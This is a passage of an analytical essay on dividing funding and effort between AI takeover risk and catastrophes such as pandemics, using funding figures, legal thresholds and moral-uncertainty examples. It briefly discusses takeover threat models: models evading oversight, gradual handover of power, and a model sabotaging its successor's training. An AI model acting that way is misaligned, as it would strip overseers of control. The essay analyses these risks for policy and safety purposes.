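This ranking puts work on AI takeover ahead of work on pandemics, the most familiar kind of non-takeover catastrophe. But if we classify catastrophes by who holds power, the top item, human power concentration, is also a non-takeover catastrophe when its harm is large enough. MacAskill warns that the sample is tiny and probably biased. He thinks human power concentration ranks high partly as a correction, because AI safety gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour.

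Hutchinson asked why people concerned with the far future had shifted their focus away from extinction, and the people she asked gave several reasons. AI now understands human wishes better than many had feared it would, and more people work on alignment, so one more researcher may add less. AI has also improved slowly enough for a few people to plan how to use it to gain power, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. American politics also looks less able to stop such people.

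She finds these reasons solid but is unsure how much to change her own priorities. Extinction is clearly permanent, whereas the effects of most political work fade within years or centuries. She also suspects that some people have changed their minds for social reasons. For instance, power concentration is easier to explain to the public, and turmoil at OpenAI made it vivid.

MacAskill replies that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the sense that matters for the far future. He expects that if AI took power, humans would usually survive, and AI would spread to the stars whether or not they did. He sees less than a 1% chance that something before 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever spreading beyond it. He thinks an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation is more than 50% likely, though one whose effects people could predict is less likely. If he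 is right, people should judge work on takeover risk by how much it improves the future, and the same standard can favour work against human dictatorship.

Another commenter, Ben Millwood, doubts that extinction is the only outcome that lasts. He argues that if space settlement would protect humanity from extinction, it could preserve ideas and institutions in the same way.

Vasco Grilo questions whether work that brings about a permanent change has a permanent effect. Suppose a campaign leads the European Union to ban battery cages for chickens forever. If the ban would otherwise have come a few years later, the campaign added only those few years. The same reasoning applies to an AI safety law that was coming anyway. This is a good reason to prefer work that would not otherwise happen, though a law that arrives two years early could still have a lasting effect if it prevents a takeover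 in those two years.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives commitments for both fields. The 2026 figure for AI is a forecast for the full year, and the biosecurity figure covers the year up to September.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and training | Biosecurity | Ratio |
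|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | over $150 million | about 7 to 1 |

Other funders are also growing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 and Longview Philanthropy $200 million. Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation may give about $100 million each, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $64 million. With smaller funders included, the estimates add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and several figures are guesses. For example, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

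The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a larger share of its funding to AI than Coefficient Giving does. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations the fund recommended that year and found that 86% of their roughly $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

These ratios are only a rough guide to how money is split between takeover and catastrophe, because AI safety money also pays for tests of whether models can help make weapons, and biosecurity money also protects against natural pandemics. In March, the OpenAI Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, spread across health, jobs and community programmes as well as AI. Its AI work includes defences against biological and cyber attacks. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which the foundation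 now considers "only one part of the puzzle".

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. *AI safety philanthropic capital* tries to estimate how much of the new wealth will reach the field. In its main scenario, annual funding starts at $0.41 billion and most of the increase comes in a single year. Such a jump would shift the best split sharply towards takeover work if catastrophe work has a few very good opportunities and takeover work has many moderate ones, as in the $10 billion example.

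Money may not be what limits either field, however. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and a new member of its AI grantmaking team would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Where people should work is therefore a separate question from where money should go. An experienced virologist might do far more good on pandemic defence than on alignment, even if the next dollar should go to alignment.

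### What laws and company rules cover

The main rules for advanced AI cover both catastrophe-scale harms and takeover risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires every provider to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with new laws, covers the same four risks. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful supervision, or evade control.

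OpenAI also has a separate policy for the most severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, which uses a higher threshold. The amount of harm that counts as severe or catastrophic varies enormously between these documents.

| Rules | Harm covered |
|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI*, incident reports | A single death, or serious harm to health, property or rights |
| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
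| OpenAI, legal compliance | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| OpenAI, severe risks | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |

The EU code defines systemic risk by negative effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole, without specifying a death toll. It gives a company ten days to report a death that its model may have helped to cause, five days for a serious cyber breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic also deliberately avoids setting a legal death threshold, though for new biological and chemical weapons it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

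A threshold determines which risks a company has to manage, but not how much effort each deserves. A government can therefore set a low threshold without considering small disasters as important as large ones. A developer could comply with SB 53 by working hard on the 50-death incidents that are easiest to foresee and doing little about takeover, even if that was a poor way to divide its effort.

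SB 53 could also miss some takeovers, because it covers only deaths, injuries and property damage from a single incident. A gradual handover of power, with the consent of companies and users, might involve no incident. The law does address an early stage of takeover by requiring large developers to assess the risk that models they use internally will get around oversight. Developers must normally send California's emergency office a summary of these assessments every three months.

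Anthropic's policy goes further and covers sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor. This is a better way to treat takeover than waiting for deaths, since the decisive act might hurt nobody. But such sabotage is difficult to test for, and OpenAI still describes most of its own levels for loss of control as exploratory, while its levels for biological and cyber risk are more settled. Companies may therefore put more effort into biological and cyber catastrophes than into takeover because they know better what to measure.

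GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that AI companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A company that improves its test for takeover risk could therefore eventually affect what the law requires of its competitors.

### Governments and philanthropists

A government and a philanthropist can agree on every probability and still be right to divide their effort differently. A government is elected and funded by people alive now, who can reasonably expect it to protect them first. A philanthropist may use private money to help people in other countries or future generations. A government can give some weight to future people, since many voters care about them, but it would need public support to make them its main concern.

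Suppose a government that counts only living people puts the harm from takeover at 10 units instead of 100, and the harm from catastrophes still at 5. If spending is as effective as before, its best division of $10 billion is $5.2 billion for catastrophes and $4.8 billion for takeover. A philanthropist who counts future people and puts takeover at 100 units would spend $0.8 billion of the same budget on catastrophes and $9.2 billion on takeover.

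If the government has already spent its $10 billion, however, the philanthropist shouldn't give anything to catastrophes. By the philanthropist's values, the next dollar now does about ten times as much good on takeover (1.8 units per $1 billion, compared with 0.18 on catastrophes). If the government had instead neglected cheap pandemic defences, the next dollar would do more good there. One respondent to the summit survey similarly argued that national security agencies would probably deal with bioterrorism, so other people should concentrate on dangers those agencies won't address.

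Governments also have tools that philanthropists lack. They can require every developer to secure its model weights, at little cost to the public budget. Jones points out that AI companies impose large risks on everyone else, so without intervention they will almost certainly do too little to reduce those risks. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. But political attention is scarce, and a legislature that can pass only one AI law should probably choose one that reduces both dangers.

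### Dividing effort under moral uncertainty

Many people don't know how much future generations should count. One approach is to average the costs across moral views, weighting each view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose someone thinks two views from the example are equally likely to be right, the government's, which puts the cost of takeover at 10 units, and the philanthropist's, which puts it at 100. The average is 55 units, so the best division of $10 billion is about $2 billion for catastrophes and $8 billion for takeover.

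Another approach is to divide the budget between the two views, which here gives each a share of $5 billion. The share for the view that counts only the living would go to work on catastrophes, and the share for the view that counts the future would go to work on takeover. The table shows the cost that remains under each view after these divisions.

| Division of $10 billion (catastrophes, takeover) | Remaining cost, counting only the living | Remaining cost, counting the future |
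|---|---|---|
| Best if only the living count ($5.2 billion, $4.8 billion) | 9.5 | 91.3 |
| Separate shares ($5 billion, $5 billion) | 9.5 | 90.9 |
| Average of the two views ($2 billion, $8 billion) | 10.4 | 87.0 |
| Best if the future counts ($0.8 billion, $9.2 billion) | 11.7 | 86.5 |

Averaging works well in this example because the result is fairly close to the best split under each view. But both views have to measure harm in the same units, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Averaging can also bring back the problem of fanaticism, with an unlikely moral theory dominating the decision instead of an unlikely event. If someone gave only a 1% chance to a view that puts the harm of takeover at a million units, the average would be about 10,000 and every dollar would go to work on takeover.

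Separate shares avoid that problem, because supporters of a view can't spend more than its share, however large the harms they claim. But they may keep spending on a danger after the best opportunities to reduce it have been funded. In the example, the last dollar spent on catastrophes does only about a tenth as much good as it would on takeover, if future people count. Supporters of the two views could do better by trading. Those who care about the future might pay for some pandemic defence early on, when it is most effective, in return for help with alignment later.

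Some choices don't require settling the moral question. In the example, the first $450 million should go to preventing catastrophes on either view, because the cheapest defences are so effective. After that, work that reduces both dangers is a reasonable compromise, since it has some value whichever view is right. Someone who is also unsure when takeover will become possible could set aside part of the budget in case that is soon. Coefficient Giving has done this by creating a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years.
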